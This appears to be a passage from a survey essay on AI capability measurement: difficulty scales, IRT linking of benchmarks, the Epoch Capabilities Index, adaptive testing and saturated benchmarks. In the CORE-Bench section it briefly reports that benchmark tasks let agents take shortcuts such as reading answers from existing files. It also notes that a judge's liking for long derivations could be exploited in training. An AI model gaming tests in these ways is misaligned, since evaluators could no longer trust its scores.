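If these bases are even roughly right, the same level means very different things on different scales. A model at level 4 in comprehension and level 3 in attention would not necessarily be better at comprehension by human standards. The exact bases are uncertain because each line rests on at most five averages, and the success rates behind those averages are estimates. But they are still a good reason not to compare ADeLe levels across scales until better human data are available.

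A scale based on human success also has an upper limit. With about eight billion people and a base of 10, an item that only one person could solve is at level 9.9. An item that nobody could solve has an infinite level, just as an item that no AI model solves has infinite difficulty under IRT. In practice the limit is much lower. In a sample of 1,000 people, a single success corresponds to level 3, and rarer successes are likely to be missed.

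### The cost of searching for an answer

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposes a measure that can rate items before any person or AI model has solved them. In the paper's test, C-test ONE, a model has to continue a sequence. One example begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", so the next term is Albania.

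Finding a rule can be hard even when following it is easy. One measure of difficulty builds on Leonid Levin's idea of a search that tries possible programs and gives more time to shorter ones. A problem's difficulty is the length in bits of the best program that solves it, plus the logarithm of that program's running time. Each additional bit of difficulty doubles the amount of searching.

In C-test ONE, the programs are hints in ordinary English and a small language model, the reference model, runs them:

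Kt = smallest value of [−log₂ P(hint) + log₂(tokens used)]

P(hint) is the probability that the reference model assigns to the hint, given the start of the sequence. Tokens are the pieces of text that the model reads and writes. If the best hint has a probability of one in a million and the model then uses 1,024 tokens to continue the sequence correctly, the hint adds about 20 bits and the running time adds 10, so the difficulty is about 30 bits. If the model can continue the sequence without a hint, only the running time counts.

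Hints let a weak model rate items that are too hard for it, because it can follow a rule that it may not find on its own. A second language model invents the sequences and looks for simple hints. It also looks for rival rules, because a sequence such as "a, b, b, c, c" could continue with c (each letter appears once more than the one before) or with d (every letter after a appears twice). The test rejects a sequence if a rival rule that is about as simple gives a different answer.

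With Qwen3-14B as the reference model, 51 of 151 generated items passed every check. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve language models, which had to produce the next five terms without a mistake. The rank correlation between an item's difficulty and success across the models was −0.79, so items with more bits were generally harder. For individual models, the correlation ranged from −0.37 for OLMo-2-7B, one of the weakest models, to −0.75. It was −0.65 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model.

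This is good evidence that the measure puts sequences in roughly the right order of difficulty for AI models. It is weaker evidence for the theory behind the measure, because simpler measures did almost as well. The hint part of the measure, without the running time, had a correlation of −0.78. The improbability of the terms shown to the model, which involves no hint, had a correlation of −0.68. With 51 items, the small difference between the full measure and the hint part alone could easily be chance.

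The numbers depend heavily on the reference model. Hernández-Orallo repeated the procedure with two other small models, and the set of certified items differed for each one. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's ability in bits, meaning the difficulty at which it would succeed half the time. Each value is calculated from the midpoint of the range reported for that reference model.

| Reference model | Certified items | Hardest item, in bits | GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, in bits |
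|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | 380 | about 160 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 190 | about 239 |
| Phi-4 | 38 | 187 | about 152 |

With Qwen3-8B as the reference model, the estimated ability is an extrapolation because it exceeds the difficulty of the hardest item. Qwen3-8B often could not follow the hints for complex sequences, and it tended to assign more bits to the same item than Qwen3-14B did. The tested models ranked in a similar order with all three reference models, but an ability of 160 bits has no fixed meaning unless the reference model is specified.

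An item's bits are also only an upper limit on its difficulty, because a better search could find a shorter hint and lower the number, even with the same reference model. The test so far covers only sequences, mostly in English and drawn from Western culture, so its success is little evidence that the method would work for programming or office tasks.

### Keeping the scale fixed as AI improves

Difficulty measured by human time, rubric levels, human success rates or search cost can stay fixed as AI improves, if evaluators keep the same human data, ratings and reference models. BRIDGE reports difficulty in hours, but its estimates can change whenever evaluators add new AI models to the calibration. Of these measures, only search cost could rate items that no human can solve, because it doesn't depend on how long people take or whether they succeed.

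A fixed scale can still stop predicting which tasks are harder for AI models. If a new generation of agents became very good at long routine work but not at noticing changes on a screen, the order of difficulty for AI would change even though the time humans take on each task stayed the same. For METR's tasks, ADeLe and C-test ONE, there is direct evidence that AI models fail more often as the rated difficulty rises, but only for the tasks and models tested. Romero and colleagues validated their estimates against human results, which cannot show whether their scale orders tasks correctly for AI. Any scale therefore has to be checked again for each new generation by testing AI models.

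A fixed scale also cannot separate greater ability from leaked answers. A model that has memorized the solution to a four-hour task will appear to have a longer horizon. METR checked for leaks by recalculating horizons without its public tasks, about 15% of the set. Most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a few machine-learning problems that required optimization, and the model was unusually good at optimization elsewhere too. Anthropic also said it had not trained on the public tasks. METR therefore attributes the drop to a few influential tasks rather than to leaked answers.

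## Can benchmarks of different difficulty be joined into one scale?

An evaluator can put an easy benchmark and a hard one on the same scale if some models have scores on both. This is called linking, and it lets the evaluator compare models that share no benchmark. The distances between models on the scale depend on which models and benchmarks the evaluator includes and on the assumed shape of the curves relating a model's ability to its score.

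### Linking through shared models

Suppose an older model has a score only on an easy benchmark, the newest model has a score only on a hard one, and two models released in between have scores on both.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| First shared model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Second shared model | 95% | 50% | 3 |
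| Newest model | not tested | 73% | 4 |

To estimate the abilities, the evaluator assumes that scores follow a logistic curve and sets the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Scores of 50%, 88% and 95% on it then correspond to abilities of about 0, 2 and 3. The second shared model, whose ability is 3, scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. The two shared models differ by one unit in ability and by one logit on the hard benchmark, so its slope is 1. The newest model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which is one logit above 50%, so its ability is 4.

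The newest model's estimated ability depends on the shared models' scores as well as its own. If the second shared model had scored 94% on the easy benchmark instead of 95%, the newest model's estimated ability would fall by about 0.4. Contamination of the easy benchmark can therefore distort estimates for the hard one. If leaked items had raised both shared models' results on the easy benchmark by half a logit, the hard benchmark would look half a unit harder and the newest model half a unit more able, even if nothing had leaked from the hard benchmark.

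### A scale for 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked a much larger collection. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and at Google DeepMind. Their formula is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The formula is the same as 2PL, but it gives the model's score on a whole benchmark instead of its chance of solving one item. The slope is lower when a benchmark's items vary more in difficulty, because the score then rises over a wider range of abilities.

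The data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Each model had scores on at least four benchmarks. Ho and colleagues chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the observed ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. They gave WinoGrande, the pronoun test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to set the scale's zero and unit, which are arbitrary in any IRT scale.

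On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year from 2023 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula contains no dates, so it did not force this trend to be steady. Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, randomly leaving out some benchmarks each time, and found a median growth rate of 0.54. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimated rate to 0.42, perhaps because progress was slower then or because the early estimates are unreliable.

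METR's time horizons measure the length of task a model can complete. A straight line relating ability to the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85, so it accounted for 85% of the variation. By this line, a gain of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, which is a doubling about every four months.

Almost any two measures of AI progress will correlate because both rise over time, so a comparison with single benchmarks is more informative. The combined scale predicted time horizons better than most of them did. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

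### Why new benchmarks look too hard

Ho and colleagues warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models score well on these, so most results lie on what they call the "flat part of the sigmoid", where the curve has barely begun to rise. A low score there could mean that the benchmark is far too hard for the models, or that it is slightly too hard and has a steep slope. If a model scores 2%, the benchmark's difficulty is 3.9 units above the model's ability if the slope is 1, but 1.3 units above it if the slope is 3.

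For example, suppose a new benchmark has a true difficulty of 3 and a slope of 4, and the evaluator already knows the models' abilities from other tests. Models with abilities of 2.0 and 2.2 should score 1.8% and 3.9%. The table shows what the evaluator would estimate from slightly different scores.

| Observed scores | Estimated slope | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 3% | 2.1 | 3.9 |
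| 2% and 4% | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 2% and 5% | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 2% and 3%, plus 31% from a new model of ability 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

If the second model scores a point too low, the difficulty estimate is 0.9 units too high, but if it scores a point too high, the estimate is only 0.2 units too low. Score errors of equal size therefore tend to make a new benchmark look too hard on average.

In the last row, adding a stronger model lowers the estimated difficulty from 3.9 to 3.0, although the items and the earlier scores are the same. At 0.55 units a year, this correction equals about 20 months of progress by the best models. In Ho and colleagues' results, the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models of 2025, but the size of that gap is one of the least certain parts of the scale.

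### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. Before fitting the curves, Epoch rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0. Where it knows the share of faulty items, it also sets the highest attainable score to 1. It estimated that 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath's original version were faulty, so a raw score of 40% on those tiers counts as about 70%.

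Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale's zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To be included, a model must have at least four rescaled scores between 10% and 90%. This rule excludes models whose scores are almost all very high or very low, but it doesn't solve the problem of new benchmarks on which nearly every model does badly.

In November 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The two anchor models have no uncertainty because Epoch fixes their values. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

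Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Fable 5.2's score is 24 points above GPT-5's, slightly more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also put the probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%. That figure assumes that the curves and the single ability describe the models correctly.

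Epoch's formula can convert an ECI value back into an expected score on each benchmark. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. The formula gives the expected scores below.

| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 87% | 99.3% |
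| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates models that score near 145 on the index better than WeirdML does, but it barely separates the two strongest models, Astra and Fable 5.2. Their five-point gap on the index corresponds to about four percentage points on WeirdML and half a percentage point on ARC-AGI. The index can still distinguish models this strong because it includes harder benchmarks.

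A model's score can shift slightly without any new tests of that model, because Epoch fits all the data together, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Fable 5.1 was at 166 by 23 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and Astra was at 169 in November. The Bayesian method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so new results for these two models or others probably explain part of the increases.

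Values also depend on how Epoch handles perfect scores. The new method can't use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch enters it as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) criticizes the index for depending on this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice matters because 99.9% is 6.9 logits above 50%, while 99.99% is 9.2 above, although most benchmarks can't distinguish the two scores.

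METR's time horizons are now one of the index's 59 inputs, so their correlation with the current index is no longer the independent check it was in Ho and colleagues' paper.

### One ability or several?

The formula gives each model a single ability, so it predicts that a more able model will do better on every benchmark. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions had an average R² of 0.81. Some of the remaining errors were systematic. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

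Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that developers specialize in different skills. They also cite Greg Burnham, who found two main patterns in nearly the same data. The first was close to general ability. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong programming with weaker vision and mathematics.

Later results show the same kind of specialization. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how to re-estimate each model's ability from one field's benchmarks while keeping the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude had a higher value in software than overall, though the shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing. In Lee's comparison, Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three in software (164 against 167), so which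 model is more capable depends on the mix of benchmarks.

These field-specific values can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics or in software, because Epoch rescales each field so that its values rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) tests the assumption of a single ability at the level of individual items. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, used multidimensional IRT, which gives each model several abilities. With two abilities, the usual formula is:

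ln(P/(1 − P)) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d

Each item has a separate discrimination for each ability, and d is higher for easier items. Ai2 fitted its statistical model to results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. The fit produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. The table shows how strongly models' scores on five of the benchmarks correlated with each dimension.

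| Benchmark | Intended to measure | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

(The safety dimension runs in reverse here, so a strongly negative correlation means that the benchmark measures it well.)

HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, mostly measures safety. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, mostly follow reasoning ability, perhaps because its questions require a model to work out who did what. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and gives higher scores to models that don't provide it, so models with stronger reasoning tend to score lower. WMDP scored this way can't be included in a scale on which higher ability always raises the score.

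BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of withheld answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumed a model would do as well on each item as on the whole benchmark. But plain benchmark averages were slightly better for ranking models on withheld items. Modeling separate abilities therefore helps more with predicting individual answers than with ranking models within one benchmark.

This is good evidence against combining safety and reasoning in one number, but only limited evidence against the ECI, which contains almost no safety benchmarks. All six of Ai2's reasoning benchmarks correlated with the same dimension, at 0.67 to 0.97. Ai2 included no programming benchmarks, so it could not have detected the specialization that appeared on SWE-bench Verified. Ai2 also cautions that the models it tested all came out by March 2025 and that other benchmarks might produce other dimensions.

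Adding abilities also makes a scale harder to estimate. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model and adds nine groups of people as test-takers, from average humans to committees of experts. It forecasts that AI will pass the top human groups in fluid intelligence in 2027 and 2028. But four of its ten runs converged on a different solution, which moved those dates by months to years.

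### What depends on the models and benchmarks chosen

Linking lets researchers compare models from different years and rank benchmarks roughly by difficulty, even when the best models have saturated the older ones. Estimates of large differences in ability are fairly reliable, since Ho and colleagues' estimates changed little when they used another benchmark to fix the scale's zero and unit or required more benchmarks per model.

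Distances on the scale are less secure because they depend on the assumed curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 and 0.864). If three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark, the two gaps in ability are equal on the logistic curve, but on the straight line the first is about one and a half times the second. Data from many overlapping benchmarks reduce this ambiguity but do not remove it. Epoch's FAQ describes the index as linear and suggests that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine distances on the scale, as they do for IQ.

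The weight of each benchmark is also partly arbitrary. Ho and colleagues used total scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual items. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give it roughly twice the weight, even though the models' answers would be the same. Using results for individual items would avoid this problem, although the choice of items would still affect which skills the scale measures.

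A single ability score also can't fully represent a change in which tasks models find hard, such as the extra gains on hard programming problems that Meng and colleagues found. When this happens, the choice of benchmarks affects how fast progress appears to be. Ho and colleagues found that growth at the frontier nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but their detection method also found accelerations in 38% of simulated datasets that contained none. The essay on the missing y-axis suggests that a shared measurement artefact may explain the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's time horizons, because people design benchmarks in response to existing models. The agreement between the two measures makes a chance result less likely, but it can't rule out a shared artefact. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and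 reasoning, where reasoning models made some of their largest gains.

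## What can still be learned from a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved?

A nearly solved benchmark can still show how cheaply and consistently models solve it, and its few remaining hard items may separate some models. But it can't directly measure ability far above the level of its hardest items. Measuring that ability requires new items, and adding them makes scores harder to compare over time.

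### Choosing items to suit each model

Adaptive testing, a method from educational testing, gives each test-taker different items. Hofmann and colleagues' version for language models, Fluid Benchmarking, works like this:

1. Estimate every item's difficulty and discrimination from earlier models' results.
2. Give the new model a first item and estimate its ability from the answer.
3. Choose the unused item with the most information at that ability, which is usually one the model has about an even chance of solving.
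4. Update the ability estimate and return to step 3, until the model has answered a set number of items or the standard error is small enough.

Hofmann and colleagues calibrated six benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, on 102 models from a public leaderboard. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 training checkpoints. To see which part of the method helped, they also tested the models on randomly chosen items, scoring them first by plain accuracy and then by estimated ability. The table shows the results with 100 items per benchmark.

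| Measure | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability | Adaptive items, ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: error in predicting a model's rank on another test of the same skill (lower is better) | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Variance: ups and downs between training checkpoints, relative to the overall gain (lower is better) | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Saturation: correlation between the score and training progress (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

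Estimating ability produces most of the gain in validity, and choosing items adaptively produces most of the reduction in variance. Adaptive selection also avoids faulty items, because these tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. With 500 items, the method's advantage in validity over plain accuracy nearly disappeared (8.3 against 9.1, where lower is better).

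The saturation result is easiest to see in OLMo2-7B. Over the last 30% of its training, its accuracy on HellaSwag stayed roughly level while its estimated ability kept rising. This helps a developer tell whether training is still working. The result is weaker evidence that the method can separate the best models on a leaderboard, because Hofmann and colleagues measured whether a model's score kept rising during training, and most of their models had about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

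Adaptive testing can only use the information the items contain. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1.5 and the evaluator wants a standard error of 0.25. That takes 29 items if their difficulty matches the model's ability, but about 650 if every item is three units too easy. If the benchmark has only 200 of these easy items, the standard error can't fall below 0.45, whatever order they come in. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes the usual rule of stopping once the standard error falls below a threshold. On a benchmark that is much too easy, a strong model could answer every item without reaching that threshold.

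Even if some hard items remain, calibration can't rank the difficulty of those that no earlier model solved. A stronger new model soon reaches these items, and the method then has no basis for choosing which one to use next. Hofmann and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models, but this helps only while some of those models still fail some sound items.

### Comparing correct solutions

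Two models can solve the same problem in very different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether those differences predict how well the models will do on harder problems. Its evidence comes from the models' transcripts, which record their reasoning, messages and tool use.

The researchers simulated saturation with past models, grouped into six-month periods. For each period, they took the three most capable models from the previous period. The items that all three had solved formed the saturated set, and the researchers used the remaining items to measure the ability that the prediction methods had to predict. The methods had access only to correct transcripts from the saturated set, so they could not infer a model's ability from its failures.

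The best method was pairwise judging. A language model reads two correct solutions to the same problem and decides which came from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours the first or second solution. The researchers then convert its preferences into ability:

ln(wins / losses) = k × (θ_new − θ_earlier)

k measures how sensitive the judge is to differences in ability, and comes from comparisons between earlier models whose abilities are known. If k is 0.8 and the judge prefers a new model to an earlier model with ability 1 in 80% of comparisons, the new model's estimated ability is about 2.7. The final estimate combines many such comparisons.

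The next table shows the mean squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The baseline gives every new model the average ability of the earlier ones.

| Field | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the error by a factor of 5.3 overall, but the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Methods that rated transcripts one at a time, or used features such as transcript length, had errors of 0.86 to 1.01.

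The 5.3-fold figure looks better than it is because the baseline assumes no progress. In coding, the average model of early 2026 was about one unit more able than the average model of late 2025, which accounts for most of the baseline's error for that period. A baseline that assumed the usual half-year of progress would be harder to beat. Pairwise judging also can't reliably rank models of similar ability. For the eight coding models of early 2026, its typical error was a third of a unit, and their abilities were all within about one unit of each other.

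Results were less reliable over a longer history. In mathematics and science, pairwise judging did not beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. The worst failure came in early 2025, when judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the models' reasoning reduced the squared error by only about half. Evaluators most need a good estimate when a new kind of model appears, but a method calibrated on an earlier kind can fail at that point.

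Judges can also reward the appearance of skill. In one example from the paper, a judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer to a physics question because it included a full derivation. The judge missed a false statement in the derivation in both answer orders. A developer could exploit such a preference by training a model to write longer derivations.

The result also depends on how the saturated set is defined. Weaker models could still fail items that the three best earlier models had solved. When the researchers kept only the items that every earlier and new model in the comparison had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 0.19 to 0.49 times the baseline's. In science it was 1.18 times the baseline's, so the judge did not help there. Part of the change occurred because the stricter rule also altered which items measured ability, but the method seems to help least when saturation is most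 complete.

Judging pairs of transcripts costs less than writing new tasks, at $55 to $105 for each six-month period. But it requires recent reference models whose abilities are known from harder items. For models from early 2026, the error in science was 0.25 when the reference models came from late 2025 and 10.39 when they came from 2023. Transcripts can therefore delay the need for harder items but not remove it.

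### Measuring more than accuracy

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept using a benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, after its scores had reached the ceiling. In each of its 45 tasks, an agent receives the code, data and basic instructions from a published scientific paper and has to reproduce the paper's results.

High scores made it easier to find faults in the tasks. Nadgir and colleagues searched the agents' logs and found 15 task errors, such as wrong reference answers and tasks that nobody could solve. They also found 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these problems. A wrong reference answer, for instance, is hard to notice until an agent does everything correctly and still fails.

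The repaired version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new. Scores were still close to the maximum. Of 20 combinations of model, scaffold and settings, one solved every task and five solved all but one. Those combinations differed more in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

The choice of scaffold also made a large difference, as the table shows. (Reasoning settings varied somewhat between scaffolds.)

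| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4, so CORE-Bench was saturated for some pairings of model and scaffold but not for others. Runs with equal scores also failed on different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two runs had different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks.

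How agents changed the original code may partly explain the differences between scaffolds. In the logs, agents that fixed a specific fault succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, so it is probably not just a result of agents rewriting more often on harder tasks.

To measure reliability, Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence predicted success no better than chance, so users could not rely on them to flag their own mistakes. More accurate agents were also more consistent, partly because an agent that always succeeds is necessarily consistent.

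Nineteen new tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, tested generalization. Twelve agents scored between 84% and 100%, so high scores carried over to other fields. With only 19 tasks, the test can't show much more, because even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%.

Five of the researchers also tried to reproduce results from 20 other papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. Working without one took about 2.1 times as long. This estimate may be biased because the participants co-wrote the study and knew when they had help, but it indicates how much time an agent can save, which accuracy scores don't measure.

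Repeated attempts can reveal differences between models on much simpler questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four related prompts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts. When they had to succeed consistently within a family, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

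Much of this drop is also arithmetic, because four independent attempts with a 97% chance of success each will all succeed only 89% of the time. The wider range of scores doesn't necessarily distinguish models better either, because measurement error grows along with the gaps. But repetition adds information when models fail in different ways. If one model always fails the same 3% of items and another has a 3% chance of failing any item, both score 97% on a single attempt. Over four attempts, the first succeeds every time on 97% of the items and the second on about 89%.

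### Giving credit beyond a pass

Some benchmarks measure a quantity, such as a program's speed, and then reduce it to pass or fail. Keeping the quantity can restore differences between the best models. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) shows this with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. Dong and colleagues grouped the ten best models into tiers of models that the test can't reliably tell apart. The contest scores gave three tiers. When they recorded only whether each run matched the median human contestant, all ten models fell into one tier, even though nearly half of all runs had beaten that human.

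Raising the pass mark only moved the problem. With the contest winner's score as the pass mark, the best of the newer models split into two tiers, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every task. Dong and colleagues propose graded credit instead:

score = ln(J / J_base) / ln(J_ref / J_base)

J is the quantity the agent achieved, J_base is a baseline and J_ref is a human or expert reference. The score ranges from 0 to 3, and a run that fails the basic correctness check gets 0. If the expert made a program twice as fast and the agent made it four times as fast, the agent scores 2. This formula separated the newer models into three tiers, while every older model still scored above zero on at least one task.

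Many benchmarks have no underlying measurement that could be used for a graded score. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and none did in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified. Graded scores can also add noise. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions where pass or fail still separated the best models, the graded score divided the models into fewer tiers than pass or fail did.

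### Replacing the items

Harder items measure higher ability directly, so no method of reusing old results fully replaces them. But they are expensive because few experts can write them, and Esposito and Zhang add that specialists may disagree about the right answers.

Some evaluators refresh their tests continually instead of waiting for saturation. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* describes a refresh schedule for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. About every six months, private tasks move into the public set and old public tasks are removed, while the official leaderboard uses tasks that remain private. This limits leaks, but new tasks that are too easy still won't separate the best models.

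The Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, is a current example of benchmark replacement. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on 27 October, adding two benchmarks, upgrading three and removing three. It replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined set of 1,000 questions and removed the saturated and public questions from another test. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MMLU-Pro, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and FrontierCode 1.1 as legacy tests. The new index includes a successor to FrontierCode 1.1.

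A model's score on such an index can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose a harder benchmark replaces one that has 10% of the weight, and a model that scored 95% on the old benchmark scores 35% on the new one. Its index score falls by six points. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models over time on one continuous scale.

Developers often change which agent benchmarks they use, or how they run them, from one leading model to the next. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports that seven developers published with their leading models between 2024 and 2026. Only about a third of the agent results in a report used the same benchmark, version, tasks and test software as the results for the developer's previous leading model.

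Replacing a benchmark's items can change the apparent speed of progress as well as the level of scores. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that had time horizons from both the original and the updated version of METR's test. On a logarithmic scale, the slope relating new horizons to old ones was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If that relationship held generally, a horizon that doubled every six months on the old test would double about every five months on the new one.

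Shared models make it possible to link the versions, but seven is a small number. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 23 to 31 shared models, if the noise and the spread of their scores stayed the same. Dong and colleagues needed only three reference agents in a simpler case. They split ALE-Bench into an easier "old" half and a harder "new" half, and re-ran those agents to link the two. The result was within one to three points of what they got by re-running every old model. However, both halves contained the same kind of contest, and a real successor often changes the kind of task as well.

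Evaluators can choose the shared models in advance to cover a wide range of ability and several model families. They need to run these models on the new version of the benchmark before developers withdraw the models.

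## What goes wrong when a score is read as a fixed measure of capability?

People can misread a benchmark score even when the items, scaffold and scoring rule stay the same. The usual mistake is to assume that the score means the same thing regardless of which models are being compared or what decision depends on it.

### Equal gains in points

A rise from 60% to 70% may represent a smaller gain in ability than a rise from 90% to 95%, even though it is twice as many percentage points. If every item has the same difficulty and a slope of 1, the first rise is an ability gain of 0.44 logits and the second is a gain of 0.75.

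Reading a score as a fixed measure of capability can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose every item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, the best model scores 60%, and the best models' ability rises by half a unit a year. Over the next four years, the top score will be 76%, 87%, 93% and 97%. The yearly gain shrinks from 16 points to less than 4, although ability grows at the same rate throughout.

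Converting percentages to logits doesn't solve the problem for every benchmark, because the conversion depends on how widely the items vary in difficulty. The table shows how much ability must rise to produce each rise in score, both on this narrow test and on a wide one whose items have the same discrimination but difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3.

| Rise in score | Narrow test | Wide test |
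|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 95% to 99% | 1.10 | 1.20 |

On the wide test, ten points in the middle of the scale represent the same gain in ability as five points near the top. A point therefore does not represent a fixed gain in ability.

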